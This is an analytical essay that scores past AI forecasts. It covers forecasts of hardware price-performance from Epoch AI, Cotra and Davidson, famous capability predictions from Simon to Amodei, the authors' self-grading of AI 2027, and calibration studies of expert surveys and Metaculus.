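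On this measure, price-performance rose by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a rate of about 40% a year, because cheaper custom chips made up an unusually large share of spending at the start of 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 49%.

Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An analyst checking in mid-2024 would have concluded that the trend had almost stopped. But a longer comparison also gives growth of 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016.

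Profit margins strongly affect these figures. At the end of 2025 the GB300 gave 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's older H100, and Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much. But Epoch AI uses the market price for Nvidia's chips and what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, so the comparison favors Google's chip. The unchanged H100 itself gave 25% more performance per constant dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, because its estimated price had fallen from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation had reduced the dollar's value.

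The series uses purchase prices for the chip module alone. A rental price also covers the server, electricity, building and owner's profit, and it can rise within months when demand is high. The series can also miss changes in purchase prices, because Epoch AI keeps one price for most chips throughout. If more expensive memory raised the price of a GB300 by 20%, a dollar would buy 17% less performance, but the series would not show the drop.

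Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses performance on 32-bit numbers to compare old and new graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. This makes the comparison consistent, but it leaves out much of the improvement that AI developers get from newer chips, which are faster with shorter numbers.

### Cotra's inputs

Bio Anchors, Cotra's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 methods. She then forecast how fast computing would get cheaper, how much developers would spend and how much better their algorithms would become.

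Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years from 2025 to 2100, which means price-performance would grow by 32% a year. Cotra gave a single value without a range, so the assumption cannot strictly be classed as a slow miss or a fast miss. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who argued that fixing such inputs at one value made the model overconfident.

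Cotra said the hardware estimates were the ones in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on the amount of computing needed for training.

She also forecast how many calculations a dollar would buy in 2025. Her 2020 figure was 0.4 quintillion (a quintillion is a billion billion), and in 2022 she raised it to 3.8 quintillion. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes her three reasons:

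- Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100 chip she had used.
- Big companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used.
- Developers were using half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of a third.

Together these give a factor of 6 to 13.5, which is consistent with her 9.5-fold increase. Most of that increase came from correcting her assumptions about existing chips and prices, so it is weak evidence of how fast chips were improving.

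The 2025 figures can be checked against the chips sold at the end of that year:

1. A dollar bought 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. Dividing by 16 gives 87.5 billion 16-bit calculations per second.
2. Three years of constant use, about 95 million seconds, gives 8.3 quintillion calculations.
3. If developers use half of the theoretical speed, they get 4.1 quintillion.

The result changes greatly with the kind of price and number format.

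| Basis | Calculations per dollar | Compared with Cotra's 2020 figure | Compared with her 2022 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 rented at $1 an hour in 2023 | 0.36 quintillion | 0.9 times | 0.09 times |
| Chips bought at the end of 2025, 16-bit | 4.1 quintillion | 10 times | 1.1 times |
| The same chips, 8-bit | 8.3 quintillion | 21 times | 2.2 times |
| The same chips, 16-bit, if servers and power double the cost | 2.1 quintillion | 5 times | 0.5 times |

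The rental row uses the price and speed given in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*. These figures are two years older than those in the other rows, so they understate how much computing a dollar could rent in 2025. If rental prices per calculation had since fallen as fast as chip prices, a dollar would have bought about 0.8 quintillion calculations, twice Cotra's 2020 figure and a fifth of her 2022 one.

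Cotra's 2020 figure was therefore too low by a factor of between 2 and 20. Her 2022 figure was close to the purchase price of the chips alone and too high for an ordinary renter. Her halving time covers 2025 to 2100, so it has only just begun to be tested. In 2023–2025, prices fell faster than she assumed, and even the slow end of the confidence interval is above her 32% a year.

### A tournament's forecasts

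Other forecasters expected much slower progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of them answered the hardware question. Their median forecast for 2024 was 0.7 quintillion calculations per dollar, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.36 and 1.5 quintillion. Their forecasts implied that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years until 2050.

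Hadshar found that the best GPUs had already passed that range in 2023, when a dollar bought about 4.2 quintillion calculations. On those figures, the 2024 forecast is a fast miss. Some forecasters had used outdated data and so predicted future prices higher than prices at the time. The comparison is imperfect because the question was about the retail price of a widely used processor. However, a two- to threefold discount for large buyers would explain only part of the gap.

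### Davidson's model and Kurzweil's $1,000

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's work. His model forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI able to do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. It combines the inputs by multiplying them:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

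"Effective compute" is the amount of computing used in the largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms. Because its three inputs are multiplied together, fast growth in one can make up for slow growth in another.

Davidson's model calculates the rate of hardware progress from spending on hardware research, with diminishing returns, rather than assuming a fixed rate. Progress speeds up once AI can do some of the research, so slow hardware progress in the 2020s would not refute the model's forecast for the 2030s. The early rates look sound so far, since Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson were both fairly close on price-performance and spending.

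The inventor Ray Kurzweil made dated claims about how much computing $1,000 would buy. Such claims are often measured against the human brain, for which Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses a standard median estimate of a million billion calculations per second. At the average price-performance of chips sold at the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 9% of that in 16-bit calculations, and with the TPU v6e at Google's own cost, it bought 23%.

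On this estimate, a forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing by 2025 would have been too early. If computing per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, the average chip would reach that level around the end of 2031. But a brain estimate ten times higher would add more than five years, so these claims depend as much on assumptions about the brain as on assumptions about prices.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kurzweil also predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. That forecast could still come true, even though $1,000 still buys only a fraction of a brain's computing power.

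### A slow input over 15 years

Suppose a forecaster assumes that price-performance will double every 2.5 years, but it actually doubles every 3.5 years. Over 15 years, the forecaster expects 64-fold growth (2^6), but the actual growth is about 19.5-fold (2^4.29). Developers then get about 30% as much computing for their money as the forecaster expected.

How long the 3.3-fold shortfall delays the arrival of an AI system depends on the other inputs. Epoch AI estimates that better training methods and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. At that rate, algorithmic progress would make up for the shortfall in 13 months. If algorithms improved by only 1.3 times a year, roughly what Cotra assumed, it would take four and a half years.

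The next table applies this to a full forecast, with spending held constant. The forecaster assumes the values in the first row and concludes that AI, which requires effective compute to grow about 3,300-fold, will arrive after 15 years.

| Price-performance doubles every | Algorithms improve each year by | AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 1.3 times | 15 years |
| 3.5 years | 1.3 times | 17.6 years |
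| 2.5 years | 3 times | 5.9 years |
| 3.5 years | 3 times | 6.2 years |

The hardware error delays arrival by more than two and a half years if algorithms improve slowly, but by only four months if they improve fast. In the fast case, AI arrives almost nine years early despite the slow hardware. A much smaller surprise in algorithms, with improvement of 1.41 times a year instead of 1.3, would have cancelled the hardware error, and AI would have arrived after 15 years, as forecast. An accurate arrival date is therefore poor evidence that a model's inputs were right.

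### Where errors offset each other

Cotra's forecast for 2025 probably relied on two inputs that were wrong in opposite directions. In 2020 she expected the most expensive training run by 2025 to use $1 billion of computing. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of that year, cost an estimated $400 million to train. If no company secretly trained a more expensive model, her spending input was 2.5 times too high. But her 2020 price-performance input was too low by at least roughly the same factor, so the amount of computing in the largest run could still match her forecast.

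Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress by too much for anything to offset. Astral Codex Ten puts her assumed improvement at 30% a year and the actual improvement at 200%, which compounds to a 65-fold difference over five years. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built.

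The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist criticised Ajeya Cotra's model for depending on Moore's law continuing. That hardware assumption proved largely accurate. The model's serious error was in its forecast of algorithmic progress, which he had mentioned only as a secondary weakness.

In 2025 John Crox put newer growth rates for computing and algorithms into Davidson's model. This moved the date when AI could automate the whole economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox then also assumed that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which moved the date to about 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to the new growth rates alone, but they only moved it to late 2034.

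Evidence from AI prices also suggests that hardware is a minor part of recent progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware improving by 49% a year would account for only a sixth to a quarter of that fall. The rest must come from better algorithms, smaller models, competition between sellers and other causes. These are prices for using models, and training costs may fall at a different rate.

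A slower fall in the price of computing delays the forecast much more when the other inputs are slow too. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' median inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was their expectation that spending on the biggest training runs would double only every 8.4 years, and the second was slower hardware progress. The effect of the halving time also compounds. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years instead of every 4.1, it is 5 times lower after 15 years and 3,300 times lower after 75.

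So far, spending has grown fast enough that slow gains in hardware price-performance are unlikely to have delayed AI progress. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold each year, far faster than price-performance is improving. But this spending adds to demand, which lets chipmakers charge more. Davidson warned in the *Takeoff speeds report* that demand could push prices back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy. Spending also can't grow this fast for long, since a $400 million training run would cost about $210 billion after five more years of 3.5-fold annual growth. Once budgets level off, any shortfall in price-performance will delay the forecast date unless algorithms improve fast enough to make up for it.

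## Forecasts about AI software that came in late

Some well-known forecasts about AI software proved too fast, even though software doesn't need the hands, permits or vehicle fleets that delayed robots and cars. The early forecasts missed by decades, and the recent ones have mostly missed by months.

Scoring forecasts about AI software requires separating claims about capability, meaning what a system can do when someone runs it, from claims about use, meaning how much people rely on it and what changes as a result. Use usually comes later, because companies have to trust a system, pay for it and reorganise work around it.

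| Claim | Deadline | Kind of claim | Verdict in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Capability | Slow miss, by 30 years |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Capability | Slow miss, by up to 59 years |
| Simon, 1960 or 1965: machines can do any human work | 1980 or 1985 | Capability | Slow miss, by at least 41 years so far |
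| Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Capability | Slow miss |
| Good, 1970: a machine far surpasses any person intellectually | 1984 to 2004 (range) | Capability | Slow miss, by 22 years so far |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Capability | Slow miss, if it means the whole job |
| Musk, 2024: AI is "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Capability | Late against the median |
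| Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Use | Partly met |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 (range) | Use | Slow miss |

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, wrote a speech in 1957 that made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes them. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Their fourth prediction was about the form of theories in psychology.

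The two men extrapolated from a few demonstrations. One program could prove theorems, another played checkers fairly well, and a computer in Illinois composed music. Simon, who gave the speech, warned that successful examples were "still very few".

IBM's Deep Blue, a vastly more powerful computer than any in 1957, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The theorem is harder to date, because "important" has no fixed meaning. AI had met any reasonable standard by autumn 2026, by which time it had solved hundreds of important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

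Simon never accepted that the predictions had failed. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was right that computers would eventually play better chess than people, but it took forty years rather than the ten he had forecast.

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, cites a history of the field according to which the first researchers believed that mastering chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess, so a forecaster who had the date right would still have been wrong about what would follow.

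### Machines that can do any work

Simon's most quoted forecast was that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, while AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* cites a 1965 book. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines still can't do every kind of human work.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines with general human-level intelligence, because Simon expected in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. These jobs included some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, and services that depend on face-to-face contact.

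However, comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine is ten times as productive as a person at accounting and twice as productive at gardening. If machines are scarce, they are best used for accounting, with the gardening left to people. Simon's sentence also begins with "technologically", which marks it as a claim about capability. That claim proved wrong, but his forecast of use was much more modest. He expected people to be "somewhat less involved" in day-to-day work after twenty years.

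The mathematician I. J. Good was one of the few early forecasters to give a range. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if it came within a century. That gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, for around 1994, give or take ten years. Both ranges were too narrow. The time he expected the decisive advance to take also grew, from 16 years in his 1962 forecast to 24 in his 1970 one.

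### The quotation attributed to Minsky

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". No such machine existed by 1978, the end of that range. If *Life* quoted him accurately, the forecast was one of the worst in the field's history.

Minsky probably didn't say it in that form. Muehlhauser found histories of AI that report that Minsky denied the quotation at the time and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with the *Life* reporter, Brad Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel about the moon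 for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to 400 years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981.

The *Life* quotation shouldn't count as a forecast, but Minsky still made one that came in late. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" few parts of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved. A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, which puts the deadline in the 1990s. In 1961 he had said more carefully that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. He died in 2016, but a forecast with "may" can't be strictly wrong.

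### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton helped pioneer deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as missed. It counts the forecast as right only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, for example by reducing their number. The number of radiologists in the United States instead rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. A February 2025 projection has the supply growing by another 26% between 2023 and 2055, with the shortage continuing.

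These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, because a doctor who ignored it and began training in 2016 would have entered a profession that was short of staff. But the figures measure employment, and Hinton's forecast was about performance. A program could read one type of scan better than any radiologist while hospitals still needed radiologists to read other scans, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. If "do better than radiologists" means better at reading one type of scan, the number of radiologists can't show whether the forecast failed.

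Hinton's forecast is more fairly read as covering a radiologist's whole job, because he concluded that the profession needed no new members. The shortage of radiologists is then also indirect evidence about the software's performance, since hospitals that can't hire enough radiologists have a strong reason to buy software that does the job better. Legal liability and slow approval could delay them, but five years after the deadline these are unlikely to explain why the profession is still growing. The forecast therefore missed because progress was slower than Hinton expected, though a test of software against radiologists across their full range of work would be better evidence than employment figures.

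### Three forecasts for 2025

In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions* judges this mostly false but adds that it is hard to evaluate because AI's abilities are uneven. An AI system can far outperform almost everyone at mathematics and still fail at tasks most adults can do. Musk's forecast fails if "smarter" means better at every mental task, but judging it by an average across tasks requires deciding how much each task counts. "Probably" means only a better than even chance, so a miss shows that progress was slower than Musk's median forecast.

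The same review includes one commentator's forecast of a 60% chance that, in 2025, one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None did. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated it. The commentator was still far closer than the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, whose median date for such a result was about 2054, according to Todd.

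Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed too, but the record is mixed. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), agents for general errands, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, struggled to attract users in 2025. Coding agents did much better. By September 2025, one of them, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

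The first half of Altman's forecast came true if a few thousand programmers handing their work to agents is enough. The second half is harder to defend. Todd reports that although AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than most forecasters had expected, large effects on GDP and employment still had not appeared by October 2026. Some software companies may have produced noticeably more, so "materially change" could be true of them even if it isn't true of companies in general.

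### What "90% of code" covers

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The six months ended in September 2025.

The most useful comparison comes from Anthropic itself, which said in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main software in May 2026, eight months after the end of Amodei's range. "More than 80%" could include 90%, but Anthropic would probably have said so if it had reached 90%. Anthropic also has early access to Claude and a strong reason to use it, so the share across all software companies was almost certainly lower. The forecast was therefore too fast for code in general, and probably for Anthropic too.

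The size of the miss depends on what people count:

- **Whose code.** Amodei didn't limit his claim to Anthropic. A figure for the whole industry would have to include banks and government agencies, which tend to adopt new tools slowly.
- **Which lines.** Suppose a team writes 1,000 lines a week, and AI then adds 9,000 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would have written before. AI now writes 90% of the team's code, yet the people write as much as they ever did.
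- **Whose work.** An engineer may specify a change in detail, reject two attempts and correct the third. If Claude typed the final version, it gets the credit for every line.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much time it saves. If writing code takes 30% of a project's time, and AI does 90% of that writing instantly, the project still takes 73% of the original time, making it 1.37 times as fast. Estimates of the real gain vary widely. In a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's staff reported in an April 2026 survey that AI made their coding about four times as fast. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, so the true figure for Anthropic is probably lower.

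Amodei's forecast came true months late. Before February 2025, Claude had written only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code, so a forecast of little change would have been much further off. The delay fits a rule of thumb from Todd, who found that events AI company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

### Why a scenario can't miss a range

*AI 2027* is perhaps the best-known forecast of fast AI progress, and its authors have publicly graded it. Published in April 2025, it describes a fictional company whose AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. It gives many dates and figures but describes only one path.

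Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 by publication. Co-author Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast" scenario. That would mean the team saw about a four-in-five chance that events would go more slowly than in the story.

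A scenario that follows a single path has no slow end, so it can't produce a slow miss. It is also almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario had 20 independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 were right would be about 12% (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, another co-author, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when each is unlikely.

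Readers can still measure how fast events have moved compared with the story. The authors calculate a pace for each prediction, where 100% means that events moved exactly as fast as predicted. At 65%, events that take 12 months in the story take about 18 months in reality.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

In February 2026, AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Some of the individual results are below, along with a later revenue comparison from Todd.

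| Measure | In the scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The test score was the clearest shortfall. It was 72% at the time of the prediction and rose by 2.5 percentage points instead of the predicted 13. Revenue, a measure of use, was slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025 and far ahead by September 2026, so the usual expectation that use lags behind capability did not hold here.

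The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged within categories, such as computing and revenue, and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, mainly because seven of them concerned computing, which was mostly on pace. Both methods are defensible, but the authors preferred the first because they thought computing should not count for almost half of the grade.

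In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Progress had probably sped up, but the group had also removed older predictions from the comparison, including those for mid-2025 test scores, on which the scenario had done badly. Part of the rise may come from that change. The group also recorded clear failures. The scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened, and it gives an American company much better security than the leading companies have.

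The team's forecasts became later during 2025. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

### The update of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on research at Anthropic, where four METR staff had spent 11 weeks. They estimated that AI progress there was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

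Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8. This put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. In August, even under the team's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. If METR's estimate is right, progress was faster than the team's own model predicted, although three months earlier the team had judged that events were moving more slowly than in its scenario.

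The evidence for this is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which may rise faster than AI's usefulness in ordinary research.

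The technology writer Ramez Naam makes that objection in detail in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. AI reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes of human work at OpenAI and nine at Google. *AI 2027* forecast that by late 2026 AI systems would complete tasks that take people months. Naam puts the gap at more than a hundredfold.

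His comparison is partly unfair to the scenario, because its authors forecast performance on METR's tests and warned that real work could be much harder for AI. His figure for OpenAI also depends on an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. But even a tenfold error in his figures would leave a large gap. Both findings may be correct, since thousands of short tasks done quickly could speed up research even if no AI system can handle a long project alone.

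Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Others disagree, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who gives this less than a 50% chance in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has an earlier deadline. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the chance of that at around 6% in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

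Lifland and colleagues call the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 likely but not certain. If none exists by the end of that year, arrival will be later than their median estimate, but that alone won't make the forecast wrong. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so the forecast couldn't be scored if the leading companies paused for a long time.

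## What complete sets of scored forecasts show

Forecasts such as Simon's and Musk's are well known partly because they failed, so they can't show which way forecasters usually err. A fairer test is to score every forecast in a set chosen before the outcomes were clear. Several groups have done this for AI. They found that forecasters mostly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but overestimated it in several other areas, including computer games and supercomputing.

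### Bias and overconfidence

A forecaster is biased if their errors tend to go in one direction. An overconfident forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow, so outcomes fall outside them too often in both directions. A biased forecaster should move their dates, while an overconfident one should keep the median dates and widen the ranges around them.

Suppose three people each make 20 forecasts, with ranges from the 10% to the 90% point, and get the following results.

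| Imaginary forecaster | Slow misses | In range, slower than the median | In range, faster than the median | Fast misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Biased towards expecting too much | 7 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Overconfident, without bias | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The biased forecaster and the overconfident one each have eight misses, so a count that ignored direction would not tell them apart.

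Researchers can test forecasts for bias and overly narrow ranges by finding where each outcome falls in the forecaster's distribution. If an outcome falls at the 95th percentile, the forecaster gave a 95% chance that it would be lower. When a forecaster is well calibrated, the outcomes' percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch near the top, progress was faster than the forecaster expected. If they bunch at both ends, the ranges were too narrow.

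Forecasts can reveal overconfidence before the outcomes are known, because two ranges that don't overlap can't both contain the answer. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% ranges on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, such as how many theorems it would prove. It was too early to grade the answers, but he concluded from how they were spread that his readers were probably overconfident. The spread doesn't show whether they expected too much or too little of AI.

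A useful set also needs forecasts that could by now have proved either too fast or too slow. The public predictions of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala studied don't meet this condition, because no such AI exists yet. Every prediction whose date has passed was therefore too fast, and none could yet have proved too slow.

### The 32 tasks of the 2016 survey

The research organisation Rethink Priorities scored the AI Impacts survey of 2016 in February 2023, about six and a half years after researchers had answered it. The method had three steps:

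1. For each of the 32 tasks, take the median number of years that respondents gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.
2. Find the chance they gave to the task being feasible within 5.5 years. Since "feasible" allows a laboratory up to a year of work, count the task as met if a system had publicly done it within 6.5 years.
3. Round each chance down to the nearest of the three values, or up to 10% if it was lower.

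By this method, AI had achieved 10 tasks, and respondents had expected about 9. The analyst put a 90% range of 7 to 15 on the number achieved, because many of the verdicts were matters of judgement. The next table groups the tasks by the probability respondents gave them. Its expected numbers are the analyst's rough estimates.

| Chance given by the 5.5-year point | Tasks | Expected to happen | Happened |
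|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 4.4 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The totals agree well, but individual forecasts were wrong in both directions. AI achieved six tasks that respondents had given less than an even chance: making a new video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, explaining moves in a game, answering open-ended factual questions, and answering questions that have no settled answer. It did not achieve four tasks that they had given at least an even chance: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, beating beginners at Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry. Rethink Priorities concluded that text generation and coding had advanced faster than respondents expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

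The survey's Brier score was 0.21, somewhat better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Rethink Priorities shifted every date and recalculated the score to check for bias.

| Change to the respondents' dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

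Neither later nor sooner dates scored better, so respondents had not generally expected too much or too little. Shuffled dates scored poorly, which suggests that respondents also had some idea of which tasks would come first, although this was a single random shuffle.

The score is imprecise because it is sensitive to rounding and to single verdicts. The median answer for handling phone banking was a 50% chance within six years, which rounding turned into a 10% forecast. A task forecast at 10% adds 0.81 to the total if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so changing one such verdict moves the average over 32 tasks by 0.025. Rethink Priorities changed its verdict on explaining game moves after Scott Alexander questioned it, which raised the score from its original 0.19. The scores for the moved dates rose by a similar amount, so the comparison still holds.

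The record for mathematics has changed since 2023. In 2016, respondents gave AI a 10% chance of proving theorems fit for top journals within ten years, and a 50% chance within 50 years. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. If those results are good enough for top journals, AI could probably do the task before the 10% date in mid-2026, so the forecast narrowly missed by being too slow.

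### The 2022 survey did worse

Alexander scored the 2016 survey separately by comparing each task with its 50% date. He found that six tasks came before that date and six came later or were overdue. Only Angry Birds fell outside the respondents' range, on the late side.

He then applied the same test to the 2022 survey, which asked mostly new respondents the same questions. Nine tasks had been achieved before their median dates and none after, but none of those dates had passed when he wrote, so no task could have been late yet. Better evidence that the forecasts were too slow is that eight of the nine were achieved before their 10% dates. With calibrated forecasts, about three of the 32 tasks would be expected to arrive that early, and eight or more would do so about 1% of the time if the tasks were independent.

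AI had already done some of these tasks when the survey went out. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. To check whether such questions had merely confused people, Alexander looked at five tasks that ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey closed. Nobody could have mistaken these for trick questions, and the median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years.

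Alexander suspects that respondents gave a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. Between the two surveys, the typical task's median date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if everyone had given the same number of years as in 2016. He also found almost no correlation, about 0.1 to 0.2, between the order in which respondents expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did.

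This also weakens the case that the 2016 respondents were well calibrated. If people tend to say "five to ten years" about any hard task, they will look well calibrated whenever the tasks take that long. The 2016 survey's even split would then be partly luck, and so would the apparent bias in 2022. But an expert who gives five years to something already achieved simply doesn't know the state of the art outside their speciality.

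### Questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from thousands of people. Some of its questions about AI are long-range, but others close within months, so many already have outcomes.

A July 2021 analysis covered 259 of these questions, of which 64 had outcomes. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes its finding as weak and inconclusive evidence that users expected faster progress than occurred. The evidence came mostly from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. The typical forecasts implied that about 17 of the events would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a number this low would come up by chance only 2.5% of the time, but they were not independent.

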